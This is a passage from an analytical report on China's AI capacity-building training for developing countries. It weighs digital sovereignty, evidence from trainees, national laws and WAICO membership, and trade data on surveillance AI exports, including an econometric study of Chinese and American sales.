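Applications suit a short visit better because organizers can demonstrate them. Liu spoke of applying AI to real problems, and the site visits presumably served that purpose. A tour at a different event suggests what such visits can convey. In October 2026, some foreign guests at the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, toured its digital infrastructure. Hu (2026), in *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*, reports that participants discussed how data on each community could improve neighborhood management and services for elderly and disabled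 people. Records that help social workers find people who live alone can also help police identify new residents, but Hu mentions only the services. Andrea Renda, a European researcher at the forum, praised the city but said that any such model should ensure local control over data.

Liu told the Peking University participants that all countries had to improve their ability to govern AI while they developed it. The ministry had been more specific at an October 2025 workshop in Shanghai, where its coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, set out three principles. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) lists them as openness to drive innovation, fairness so that all countries benefit, and joint governance centered on the United Nations. All three concern relations between countries, so they give a data protection official no guidance on questions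 such as whether police should need a warrant for a face search.

Renan Gaya, who directs data and AI work at Brazil's ministry for public services and spoke at the opening ceremony, praised China for sharing open-source models and training. China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026) also quotes Gaya's warning that AI could "create new forms of technological dependence", which applies equally to a country that replaces American suppliers with Chinese ones. The praise is weak evidence because an invited speaker quoted in the host's state press is unlikely to complain. China Daily also reports that officials and experts at the workshop asked for skilled people, infrastructure, models and expertise in governance. These requests are more informative because they match what their governments say elsewhere.

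### What the ministry counts as results

China released a progress report on the 2024 plan at the Xiong'an forum. Asked about it on October 26, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it reviewed two years of cooperation results, practical experience and cases. 中国网's *外交部：欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026) has the fullest version of these remarks. Guo listed the UN resolution, the Group of Friends and the plan itself as achievements from 2024, and mentioned "major actions" since then without naming any. According to Guo, the report's guiding idea is that access to technology is the starting point and independent development is the goal.

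The three achievements Guo cited are all diplomatic, and one is the document whose results the report was reviewing. Guo did not say how many people had been trained or mention the ten promised workshops. Although the stated goal was independent development, Guo named no country that had gained a capability since 2024. Guo also did not discuss how governments use AI after their officials return home.

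Other Chinese sources give some concrete results. 千龙网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之四* (2026) reports that China handed over a second version of the MAZU weather system to Djibouti at the Shanghai conference in July. At the same conference, China published its third annual collection of case studies of its AI cooperation, with ten cases, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). These sources can show that particular projects exist, but ten successes selected by their sponsor don't show how many other projects failed. Neither the handover nor the case studies would show whether a workshop changed anyone's view of how to govern AI.

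### Digital sovereignty

The program's most consistent theme is that each state should choose its own path in AI. Guo said in October that China advocates respect for every country's "digital sovereignty". Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) quotes Guo, in translation, as saying that every country has the right to the "foundational capabilities" for developing AI independently and to a path "suited to its national conditions".

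The principles China promotes at its AI workshops combine the claim that every country should have the people, computers and data to build AI for itself with the claim that outsiders should not tell a country how to use it. A government can accept the first claim and still welcome outside scrutiny.

Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist and member of a UN advisory body on AI, wrote *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024) for the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. In the essay, Zeng argues that training data should come from local sources so that AI reflects local cultures, and that every country has the sovereign right to train its own talent. This argument has an obvious appeal to a country whose ministries run on foreign software and whose languages foreign companies neglect.

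Some projects fit this description. Tao (2025) reports in *South-South cooperation* that a Chinese-Southeast Asian laboratory helped Malaysia create a language model that complies with Islamic law, and that a joint center is helping Laos develop a national model. The Malaysian model reflects a choice that neither Beijing nor Silicon Valley would have made for itself. But Tao adds that such partnerships speed up exports of Chinese models, Huawei chips and cloud services. A country can therefore gain control over its model's output while becoming more dependent on the company that supplies the hardware, which is close to the illusion Erie and Streinz describe.

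The claim about judgment gives governments a way to deflect foreign criticism. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, as quoted in 人民日报's *人工智能应该是造福全人类的国际公共产品* (2026), gives all states an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In the 2024 speech, Wang said that judgments "based solely on one's own values" would only create division. Suppose a government uses facial recognition to identify people at a protest, and a foreign parliament condemns the arrests. The government can answer that the system suits its national conditions and that the parliament is imposing foreign values. The argument then shifts to the parliament's right to speak, and the government never has to defend the arrests.

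The principle concerns relations between states, so a government cannot use it to answer criticism from its own courts, journalists or citizens. Wang's word "solely" also leaves room for critics to cite the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, because most states have ratified it and so agreed to its terms.

The main weakness of digital sovereignty as a principle is that it does not settle who decides for a country. In Brazil, Congress and the courts can overrule a ministry that wants a surveillance system, while in Belarus the president usually decides. Both countries are founding members of WAICO, and both can endorse the principle sincerely. It protects them equally from outside pressure, even though Brazil has public debate over such decisions and Belarus does not.

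### The course that reached Gondar

In May 2026 the Ethiopian academic Kedir Yassin Hussen spent six days teaching staff and students at the University of Gondar the curriculum of an AI computing program Kedir had recently attended in Beijing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, runs the program with Peking University and an African Union research council. The first group, in April, came from ten African countries, according to China Economic Net's *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (2026).

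The lecturers studied processor architecture (how chips carry out calculations), compiler optimization (making programs run faster on a given chip), and distributed training (sharing the work of training one model across many machines). They practiced on FlagOS, the academy's open-source software for running AI on different kinds of chips. The organizers want universities to use idle or outdated machines for teaching, which helps institutions that cannot afford new ones.

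One test of whether a lecture carries a norm about state power is whether it would have to change in a country where police need a warrant. A lecture on distributed training would stay the same, but one on linking cameras, police records and emergency services in one command center would need a new part on who may search what, and with whose permission. By this test, the computing course carries neither state-controlled nor rights-based norms. Kedir's students could use what they learned to detect crop disease, track dissidents or build software that hides people's identities.

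The course forms technical habits, since students who learn on FlagOS will find it easier to keep using it. FlagOS also runs on many kinds of chips, which makes it easier to buy Chinese ones. But a university can copy and alter open-source software without asking its maker, so it depends less on that maker than a police force depends on the vendor of a closed command platform. The course may also teach a norm of sharing, since the lecturers are expected to train others when they return.

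African academics described other limits at the Shanghai conference in July. Fitsum Assamnew Andargie, who leads an AI laboratory at Addis Ababa University, said researchers spent more time on experiments than on services other people could use. Khaled Ghedira, vice-chair of the African Union's research council, said some of the first group had begun teaching what they had learned, but that the work would need African ownership and long-term partnerships to continue.

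Governance seminars, by contrast, teach few skills and consist largely of claims about what governments ought to do. The known lessons of the Foreign Ministry's workshops are that AI should be open to all countries, that the United Nations should lead, and that states should choose their own paths. The teachers openly present these as norms. None of them requires surveillance, but they fit a state-controlled system better than one that submits to outside review.

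### Skills or support

The case for seeing the program as help starts with a real shortage. The African Union's AI strategy treats the lack of skilled people and computing power as barriers to wider use. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) describes the foundations countries need before they can adopt and adapt AI, including connectivity, computing power and suitable data. Johnson Tamunopreye Bareyi, a Nigerian communications official, told China Economic Net that Nigeria wanted Chinese help with both people and infrastructure. No Nigerian university had a place in the first computing course. On this view, the unanimous UN resolution shows that China is meeting a demand that already existed, and sovereignty means only freedom from a few foreign companies. By the same reasoning, a poor country that refused the training would remain dependent while it waited for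 a sponsor with better principles.

Basu makes the strongest opposing case, arguing that China's training and diplomacy are complementary because training expands its material power and diplomacy makes its state-centered approach to AI look legitimate. The Group of Friends gives Beijing a regular audience at the United Nations. Basu expects China to use WAICO to reach agreement among the organization's members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Basu also expects Beijing to keep control of the technology it shares, for instance through models that censor talk of the right to protest. If Basu is right, how officials draft, negotiate and vote after a workshop matters more than what they learn to build there.

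Public statements support some of this. Guo said the global system would not become fairer unless developing countries gained capacity together, and called for them to have more "representation and voice". The Foreign Ministry therefore presents training as a way to change who makes the rules. The prediction about WAICO is less certain because the organization has barely begun. Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. The signatures since July have made that remark outdated, although joining an organization does not mean accepting its founder's principles.

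Basu also observes that any leading power tries to spread its approach, as the United States did with its rules for the internet. Saying that China seeks support is therefore a weak criticism unless it explains what the support is for. China's published plans and speeches prove less than critics fear, because they don't call for governments to monitor their citizens. In them, China asks other states to accept a rule that nobody abroad may object if a government does so.

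The two accounts can both be true of a single workshop, where an official gets useful advice and China gets a sympathetic listener. But they imply different choices about whom China invites. For a program meant mainly to relieve the shortage, China would favor lecturers and engineers, regardless of how their governments vote at the UN. For one meant mainly to win support, it would favor diplomats and regulators, especially from undecided countries. The computing course fits the first pattern, and the six-day workshops look more like the second. A breakdown of the 5,000 places by participants' country and employer would do more to settle the question than another progress report.

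## Trainees, laws and votes: whether recipient governments adopt the norms

Course files and speeches can show what China teaches. To find out whether trainees and their governments adopt these lessons, researchers have to question trainees after they return, read the laws their parliaments pass, and look at what their diplomats sign. Several studies have followed officials, journalists and students who trained in China. None assigned places at random, and none covers people who took an AI course, a safe city seminar or a police course on surveillance, so any conclusion about AI training is an inference from courses on other subjects.

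### What trainees brought home

The most detailed figures are for farm officials. For a 2014 policy brief from the China Africa Research Initiative at Johns Hopkins University, a researcher sat in on two courses in China and interviewed 32 civil servants in Ghana and Zimbabwe, 29 of whom had taken courses in China. All 29 held very positive views of China, and some said the trip had changed their low opinion of Chinese technology. But only nine gave examples of using what they had learned. Two were still testing it on small plots, and 18 had not been able to apply it. One Ghanaian official had taken a course on tea, which does not grow in the region where the official works.

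Many of the 18 lacked money to apply the lessons. Even the main success in the brief, a Zimbabwean cassava specialist who started a pilot project based on a 2008 course, needed a grant from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Safe city systems often come with a Chinese loan, so a police chief may find it easier than an agronomist to act on a course. The farm officials' results could therefore understate the effect of safe city seminars.

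Maria Repnikova, a political scientist at Georgia State University, interviewed Ethiopian officials and journalists who had attended Chinese courses. She told Weiss (2021), in *Does China actively promote its way of governing*, that they admired the speed of China's development but struggled to recall specific lessons. Some trainers of civil servants had adopted their hosts' teaching methods, yet Ethiopia's governance academies still drew more of their content from the West than from China. Trainees also told Repnikova that lectures on village elections and Party consultation had surprised them, because Western media had led them to expect only repression. This change in their beliefs about China may make one-party rule look more normal, but it falls short of wanting Chinese rules at home. *Chinese Agricultural Training Courses for African Officials*, which draws on fieldwork in China, Ethiopia,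 Ghana and Zimbabwe, likewise rejects the idea that the courses push a single "Beijing Consensus".

Courses for journalists resemble courses on AI governance more closely, because they deal with how a profession should treat the state. *Navigating contrasting journalisms* (2025) reports interviews with 35 journalists from 15 Latin American countries who had trained in China. The journalists complained that they could not reach sources or work as they would at home, and overall they rejected the Chinese approach to journalism.

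Emeka Umejei, a Nigerian media scholar, found a different effect when interviewing journalists from 14 African countries. Umejei told Parete, in *We Thought We Were Going to Learn About Journalism*, that many cared little about the quality of the teaching because the money they saved on a trip could buy a car or build a house. After they return, they join a WhatsApp group that the Chinese embassy uses to circulate talking points. Members avoid criticizing China because they fear losing the next trip. By this account, the training changes what journalists publish but not necessarily what they believe. Umejei is a critic of China's media work, and the interview doesn't include a count of how many people censor themselves.

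*Sponsored Press Trips as an Avenue of Foreign Influence* (Carter, 2024) has a comparison group, which the interview studies lack. Carter used American lobbying disclosures to identify 16 sponsored trips to China between 2011 and 2018, involving 47 media outlets. The study compared more than 15,000 articles from outlets that went on a given trip with more than 26,000 from outlets that went at another time. Both groups were willing to go, which removes part of the selection problem. After a trip, participating outlets presented China's rise as less threatening and shifted from human rights toward economic cooperation. The effect lasted about three months, the full period Carter analyzed after each trip, so it may have continued beyond that. An outlet might still have accepted a trip when it was already planning more business coverage.

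Longer stays do not reliably produce stronger support. Several Ugandan graduates of Chinese universities told The Diplomat (2020) that they doubted China's motives in their country, and some had experienced racism as students. In Megatrends Afrika's *African Scholars in China* (2026), Carolin Formella and Tobias Heidland traced 33,021 Africans with Chinese education through LinkedIn. Most went home, where universities employed the largest group and others joined governments, telecommunications companies and construction firms. The researchers say their data cannot measure soft power. Engineers trained inside Africa may gain little. In *Connection issues* (2021), Tugendhat studied Huawei's training centers in Kenya and Nigeria and found no significant transfer of knowledge that could upgrade either country's telecommunications industry.

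Training in the other direction has equally uncertain results. Zhou and Xin examined how the Chinese Communist Party manages officials it sends to study in established democracies and concluded that the experience does not necessarily lead them to value democracy.

Goodwill is a much more common result than imitation in these studies, but it can still affect AI policy. A regulator who hopes for another invitation has the same reason as a reporter to keep quiet about a Chinese camera contract. A ministry in a recipient country with 50 qualified candidates for 25 places could find out how often this happens by drawing lots, then interviewing both groups before the course and a year after it.

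### Laws that resemble China's

Two laws can look alike because their drafters wanted the same thing. To show that one was copied from the other, a critic needs to establish which came first and find provisions that no other source explains. Evidence of contact between the drafters helps. The critic must also consider whether the government would have passed the law anyway.

Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law is the most frequently cited example. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) called it largely a "copy-and-paste version" of China's. Researchers from the free speech organization ARTICLE 19 took a similar view in Global Voices' *How China’s model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (2025). ARTICLE 19's 2025 report, *Cybersecurity with Chinese Characteristics*, covers Vietnam, Pakistan and Indonesia, and the organization accuses China of smuggling repressive norms into all three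 through development projects.

| | China's law | Vietnam's law |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | November 2016 | June 2018 |
| In force | June 2017 | January 2019 |
| Banned content | Includes inciting subversion and spreading false information that disrupts social order | Includes denying the revolution's achievements and offending national heroes |
| Data that must stay in the country | Personal and important data held by operators of "critical information infrastructure" | User data held by online services, including foreign platforms |
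| Police access | Companies must give the police technical support | Companies must hand over user information on the police's written request |
| Lead agency | Cyberspace Administration | Ministry of Public Security |

The dates of the two laws make it possible that Vietnam borrowed from China, and the laws combine similar powers. Neither requires police to go to court before asking a company for help. But their data rules differ. China had already blocked Google and Facebook, so its drafters concentrated on domestic infrastructure. Vietnamese people used both platforms every day, and Vietnam's drafters wrote a rule to cover both companies.

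Vietnam also had most of the law's elements before China's law existed. A 2013 decree required social networks and news aggregators to keep at least one server in the country for inspection, and the penal code already punished "propaganda" against the state. According to Freedom House's *Vietnam*, legal measures that could weaken encryption took effect in July 2016. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* reports that Vietnam expelled, convicted or imprisoned more than 25 bloggers in 2017.

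Vietnam's government had strong motives of its own for passing the cybersecurity bill. In 2016 a steel plant's toxic discharge killed fish along the central coast, and anger spread through blogs and social media. PCIJ's *VIETNAM* describes the protests of June 2018, which were partly against the bill, as the largest nationwide since 1975. The National Assembly passed the bill by 423 votes to 15 two days after the protests began.

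The training record adds little. Governance exchanges between the two Communist parties go back to the 1990s, according to the Atlantic Council study, so almost any Vietnamese law passed this century came after some Chinese teaching. An activist quoted by RSF said Vietnam's cybersecurity police trained in China but offered no evidence. Vietnam's drafters had probably read the Chinese law, and it may have influenced how they combined these powers in one statute. That law is much less likely to be why they wanted to control speech online, because Vietnam was already doing so.

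Pakistan is a weaker case. The ARTICLE 19 researchers told Global Voices that the country's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act reflects core elements of China's 2017 law. But Pakistan's parliament passed the act in August 2016, three months before China's legislature adopted its own law and eight years before the Xinjiang Police College course for Pakistani police. China had already published drafts, but Pakistan's bill dated from early 2015. The section that lets the telecommunications regulator block content cites "the glory of Islam" and the security of Pakistan, in words taken almost unchanged from Article 19 of the country's 1973 constitution. Chinese ideas could have influenced later amendments or the way officials apply the act, but they did not supply its original text.

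Even critics make weaker claims about Chinese influence in Thailand. ARTICLE 19 (2024), which examined Chinese digital cooperation with four Asian countries, reports that agreements with China strengthened controls the Thai military had imposed after its 2014 coup. It adds that Thailand has considered a firewall like China's and that the agreements are secret, which makes their effect hard to measure. Thailand's main internet law, the Computer Crime Act, dates from 2007. In 2015 the military government proposed routing all internet traffic through a single gateway, but it retreated after a public outcry.

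Thai lawmakers did not follow any one foreign model. On one day in February 2019, the military-appointed legislature passed a cybersecurity law and a privacy law. The cybersecurity law lets officials act against the most serious threats without a prior court order. The privacy law follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation but exempts state security agencies. A count of laws that resemble European ones would include the privacy law, even though it exempts the agencies most likely to use facial recognition.

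### Whose text is in the new AI rules

If Chinese training were changing how recipient governments write AI rules, the strategies and bills they have published since 2023 should contain Chinese wording. Researchers have instead found mostly European, international and local language. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) compares African rules with the EU AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. It reports that the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, published in July 2024, shares some language with the EU Act but sorts risks differently. The EU grades AI systems from minimal to unacceptable risk, while the African Union groups harms by type, including threats to African values and damage to the environment. For the environment, its drafters had in mind pollution from mining and oil and the water that data centers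 use.

Nigeria's House of Representatives gave four combined AI bills a second reading in December 2024. The one that Okolo and Raji examine most closely requires AI systems to respect human rights, privacy and fairness, but lacks the EU's risk levels and detailed legal duties. A 2023 Kenyan bill would create a professional society for robotics and AI and require licenses. Okolo and Raji list privacy, accountability and inclusion among its principles, and report critics' complaint that the bill has no effective means of enforcement. Despite these principles, licensing could let a government exclude developers it dislikes.

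UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, provides another common model. In November 2021 its member states, including China, adopted by consensus a recommendation on AI ethics under which governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. A country that copies the UNESCO text is therefore adopting language that China endorsed without giving up its own camera networks.

In 2019 the Pan-African Parliament adopted a Model Police Law that calls for apolitical police forces answerable to parliaments. *China's Policing Models Make Inroads in Africa*, from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, contrasts this law with the principles of China's police training. The center also points to legal training, the kind most likely to affect legislation. The legal forum of the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation, which works on harmonizing Chinese and African laws among other subjects,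 has trained more than 40,000 African lawyers since 2000. An analyst could start looking for Chinese influence on statutes by checking which of these lawyers later drafted legislation.

Formal texts are a limited guide to whether governments adopt the norms. Okolo and Raji used the EU and the OECD as their points of comparison, so they could have missed borrowing from China. Many of the rules are also not binding. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer and found that only 22% of provisions on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) were in binding law. They trace the legal concept of general-purpose AI to the EU AI Act and count Kenya and Nigeria among the places drafting the most demanding duties for AI providers. A ministry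 can copy European wording from a public document for free, but it must pay for independent inspectors every year.

Ministries in the same government may therefore adopt different norms. Digital ministries may write AI strategies with help from UNESCO or the African Union, while interior ministry staff learn their working habits at Chinese police colleges. The strategy would then resemble European ones, but surveillance cameras would operate under rules that parliament had not debated.

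### What a signature commits a government to

The General Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, so no government had to take a side. The United States supported it, and three months earlier China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Support for either resolution does not show whether a country favors state control or rights, because almost every government wants cheaper access to AI.

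Contested votes are more informative. In December 2019, the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed and Western governments opposed as a threat to free expression. But even a contested vote might reflect a trade deal or an old alliance more than the interior ministry's plans.

Joining WAICO, the Shanghai-based organization for AI cooperation, takes more effort than co-sponsoring a resolution. A list SESEC published in August 2026 had 37 members, about a quarter of the number of countries that co-sponsored China's resolution. Sixteen were in Asia, counting Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. A Chinese research center estimated that the members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, although China accounts for a large share of both.

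Several WAICO members also belong to rights-based initiatives. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia take part in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which works under the OECD's principles and is treated by SESEC as WAICO's counterpart. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and joined WAICO less than two years later. Cameroon became an observer on the Council of Europe's AI committee in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues, and a founding member of WAICO in 2026. No African state took part in negotiating the convention.

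Okolo and Raji list 13 African countries as having an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Six of them have also joined WAICO: Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Senegal and Zambia. The other seven, which include Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda, have not. WAICO did not exist when these governments wrote their strategies, so the split is not evidence that WAICO influenced them, but it does show that a country can have a strategy and also join Beijing's organization.

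Membership in WAICO is weak evidence of how a government uses AI at home because joining requires so little. According to Fudan University, ministers and ambassadors signed for the members that joined at the end of July, and a chargé d'affaires represented Vietnam. They could sign without changing any police procedure. WAICO does not examine how its members use AI, so a government that respects privacy and one that tracks dissidents can both gain by joining.

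Staying out of WAICO is equally weak evidence of a government's norms. Thailand and Egypt were not on SESEC's list, but both governments have prosecuted people for what they post online. Using WAICO membership to identify states with state-controlled AI norms would include Brazil and exclude Egypt.

### How much support China has won

Arindrajit Basu, a researcher on cyberspace governance at Leiden University, judged in May 2026 that China's AI vision had yet to win "wholesale buy-in" from developing countries. Basu argues that they are selective about which Chinese products they use and which seminars they attend, and want to keep working with China, Europe and the United States. Many will consider a vision of AI built around public order, but they also see value in human rights safeguards. A decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy did not bring these countries into line, and Basu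 expects the same with AI. In this view, the spread of internet shutdowns and content blocking, including in democracies such as India and Indonesia, comes mainly from domestic politics.

The evidence from trainees and legal texts fits this judgment well. Many governments have since joined WAICO, but their overlapping memberships support Basu's larger point about keeping several partners.

A critic could object that "wholesale" is too strict a test. Even if developing countries do not embrace its doctrine, China gains a good deal when they stay silent about one another's surveillance, buy systems that connect police databases by default, and exempt their security services from privacy laws. A government could do all three while citing the EU AI Act in its national strategy, and it would count as unconvinced on Basu's kind of evidence.

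The same critic could add that influence works slowly and through people who never make policy statements. Formella and Heidland argue that engineers and procurement officials trained in one system tend to build in it, and that their choices of standards and equipment are hard to reverse. Developing countries that want help with safeguards also have one fewer place to ask. Basu notes that the United States left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, at the start of 2026.

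The objection is persuasive that China could gain without governments openly endorsing its norms, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If silence, purchases and legal exemptions all count as adoption, then so does Thailand's exemption for its security agencies, even though its generals did not need foreign training to want one. A critic who attributes such choices to China has to show that the same governments would have chosen differently with another supplier or none.

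## Trade records: which governments buy surveillance AI, and from whom

Purchases are easier to count than beliefs or borrowed wording. A government that buys a safe city system has adopted the technology, whatever its officials think of China, and the seller often announces the deal. Researchers have collected these announcements to find out whether Chinese companies sell mainly to governments that already restrict their citizens, and whether those governments buy when they face protests. The records cover sales, not training courses, so they don't show who trained the buyers.

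### Feldstein's index

Much of this work starts from a list in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) by Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Feldstein searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries for safe city systems, facial recognition and "smart policing" (software that analyzes data to guide police work). At least 75 countries used one or more of them. Chinese companies supplied 63 of those countries and American companies 32. Huawei supplied at least 50, while the largest supplier from outside China, Japan's NEC, supplied 14.

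Feldstein found surveillance AI in 51% of advanced democracies, 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the countries in between, and concluded that regime type was "a poor predictor" of adoption. Military spending predicted it better, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had the technology. Feldstein expected the quality of a country's institutions to matter more for how its government used the tools than for whether it bought them.

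The index records only whether a technology is present, so a single city's project counts as much as a national network. It also depends on what companies and governments make public. Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers. He left out several countries, including Belarus and Hungary, because the evidence for them was only anecdotal.

*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, found that the index missed many sales by Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker that sold AI cameras in virtually every country. A facial recognition model that Hikvision had deployed in Xinjiang was on sale online in the United States. The index also counted some ordinary cameras as AI, including two installations from 2009. Feldstein removed the sources for those cameras but defended leaving out scattered sales, because the index was meant to capture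 large-scale government use. Feldstein argued that a few cameras in a police department reveal little compared with a thousand linked to a command center.

An update raised the total to 97 countries. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) classed 52 of them as democracies. The update also counts social media monitoring, which was not one of the 2019 paper's three categories, so the wider definition may explain part of the increase.

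### From 1,300 citations to 1,636 deals

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and two other economists, builds a record of trade from the 1,300 citations in Feldstein's 2019 bibliography. A program extracted the exporting country, importing country, year and company from each source. A research assistant then checked whether each source described a real deal and found that only 313 did.

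The economists next searched the website of every company in the index and news about it, which added 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. To find companies that Feldstein had missed, they repeated the search for 2,878 facial recognition firms listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. The final count was 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to 136 countries. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals (about 15%) and American companies 215 (about 13%), so companies from other countries made more than 70%.

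The dataset defines surveillance AI broadly. Its examples include a Huawei safe city in Laos, a German company's security system for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao, and an Israeli company's help with a Brazilian drug investigation. It also includes sales to private buyers, on the grounds that they often act as go-betweens for governments. China has the most smart city deals in the dataset, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

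The study has gone through several versions. In a March 2022 outline, *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues hypothesized that China had an advantage in this technology and that its exports had a political bias. Full drafts followed in 2023, including an NBER working paper, and the latest version dates from 2025. The main estimates barely changed, but the numbers of deals were not always consistent. The introduction to the January 2023 draft gives 201 Chinese and 128 American deals, while its data section gives 250 and 215. According to Kao's website, the *American Economic Review* invited the economists to resubmit the paper in 2025.

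### The interaction term

The number of deals alone says little about whether China is unusual, because China exports a great deal of almost everything. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods in United Nations trade statistics, and limited both to the 100 largest economies. Their model for each pair of countries and each technology is:

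trade = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China × AI) + controls + error

The outcome, trade, is 1 if the exporter sold that technology to the importer and 0 otherwise. "China" is 1 when the exporter is China, and "AI" is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The interaction term is the product of the two, so it is 1 only when both are 1. Its coefficient, β₃, measures how far Chinese sales of surveillance AI differ from what the separate China and AI effects would predict when added together. The controls include both countries' economic size and the distance between them.

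Exporters other than China were 35.6 percentage points less likely to have sold a given country surveillance AI than another advanced good (β₂ = −0.356). China was 11.8 points more likely to have done so (β₂ + β₃ = −0.356 + 0.474 = 0.118). The interaction coefficient, 0.474, is the difference between those two gaps, although Beraja and colleagues describe it as the gap between China's exports of surveillance AI and its exports of other advanced goods. China still stands out, since the estimate for the United States, the second-largest exporter, is more than ten points below 0.474.

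Differences in the data could account for part of this advantage. The data on AI sales come from announcements, while the data on other goods come from official trade statistics, which don't depend on companies seeking publicity. If Chinese companies advertise foreign contracts more eagerly than their competitors do, the model will overstate China's advantage.

### Which governments buy from China

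To see who China sells to, the economists kept only Chinese exports and replaced the China variable with one for the buyer's regime. This variable equals 1 for "autocracies and weak democracies", meaning countries with a Polity score below 7. The usual convention counts a score of 6 as a democracy, so this group is slightly wider than its name suggests.

The new interaction coefficient is 0.222, which means that, compared with China's other advanced exports, its surveillance AI leans toward less democratic buyers by about 22 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate could vary by chance, is 0.103. About two standard errors on either side of the estimate give a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.42, so the true figure could be close to zero or twice as large. The same estimate for American exports is −0.015, with a standard error of 0.077, so there is no sign of a lean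 in either direction. In a model with both exporters, the difference between them is 0.324 (standard error 0.103), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

This result is compatible with Feldstein's remark about regime type. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies made an average of 18.2 purchases of surveillance AI, 1.6 of them (about 9%) from China, while countries in the other group averaged 8.5, with 2.2 (26%) from China. Regime type is a poor guide to whether a government buys surveillance AI but a better guide to whom it buys from. Researchers who studied Huawei's exports, discussed in the next section, reached a different conclusion about regime type.

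According to the September 2023 version, 44% of Chinese deals and 24% of American ones were with autocracies and weak democracies. The averages above imply about 60% for China, so deals are probably counted differently in the text and the table.

The lean toward less democratic governments may partly be a lean toward poorer ones. Beraja and colleagues repeated the estimate with 167 other characteristics of the buyer in place of regime type, one at a time. Regime type had one of the largest positive coefficients, but a large labor force (0.237) and high energy production (0.290) had larger ones. The coefficient for above-median national income per person was −0.242, so China's surveillance AI leaned toward low-income countries about as strongly as toward less democratic ones. Many countries are both poor and less democratic, and testing one characteristic at a time cannot separate the two.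 The same pattern could come from cities with small budgets and high crime rates or from national governments that want to watch the opposition.

Other results also point to practical demand. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those with little AI investment of their own were more likely to buy from China. A government without domestic suppliers has to buy abroad, whatever it plans to do with the system.

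American companies' restrictions on sales do not seem to explain the pattern. Microsoft, IBM and Google limited their sales of facial recognition, starting with Microsoft in 2018. When the economists used only deals from before 2018, American exports leaned even more toward mature democracies. However, the Chinese coefficient fell to 0.166 (standard error 0.099), so its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

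Another check used only the deals in Feldstein's bibliography. Its coefficients for China match those for the deals before 2018 to three decimal places, while those for the United States differ. Two different samples are unlikely to produce identical results, so one set of figures for China is probably a copying error.

### Aid and technology as a bundle

Critics often describe Chinese surveillance systems as part of a package of loans, construction and training. Feldstein wrote in 2019 that soft loans often accompanied Chinese sales pitches, and that countries such as Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not get the technology without them. If Chinese aid generally led to such sales, the countries that received the most aid should also be the most likely to buy.

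Beraja and colleagues tested whether Chinese aid explains why less democratic governments buy surveillance AI from China, and found that it does not. They added the total aid each country received from China to the model, along with its interaction with surveillance AI. The coefficient on that interaction was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.049, and the estimated lean toward less democratic buyers hardly changed, from 0.222 to 0.218. In the September 2023 version of the paper, they had also tested political alignment, measured by votes at the United Nations, and reported that it did not account for the lean either.

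The aid result counts against the broad claim that China's aid recipients are generally its surveillance customers. But a project with its own state bank loan, like the Philippine camera network, can still depend on that loan even if the country's total aid is modest. When the economists split aid into types, direct financing came closest to a positive relationship, with a coefficient of 0.036 and a standard error of 0.021. This is weak evidence, but direct financing is the type of aid where a link between loans and sales would appear.

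The test also can't show whether training leads to sales. Three weeks of classes for 25 officials cost very little compared with a railway or a power station, so a country could send hundreds of officials to China without changing its aid total much.

Some purchases start with the buyer. An interior ministry official in Thailand told Feldstein that China "doesn't give AI" and that Thais had to ask for it. Many governments also buy from several countries at once. In Saudi Arabia, for example, Feldstein found Huawei working on safe cities, NEC selling facial recognition cameras, and the British arms maker BAE supplying mass surveillance systems.

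### Purchases in years of unrest

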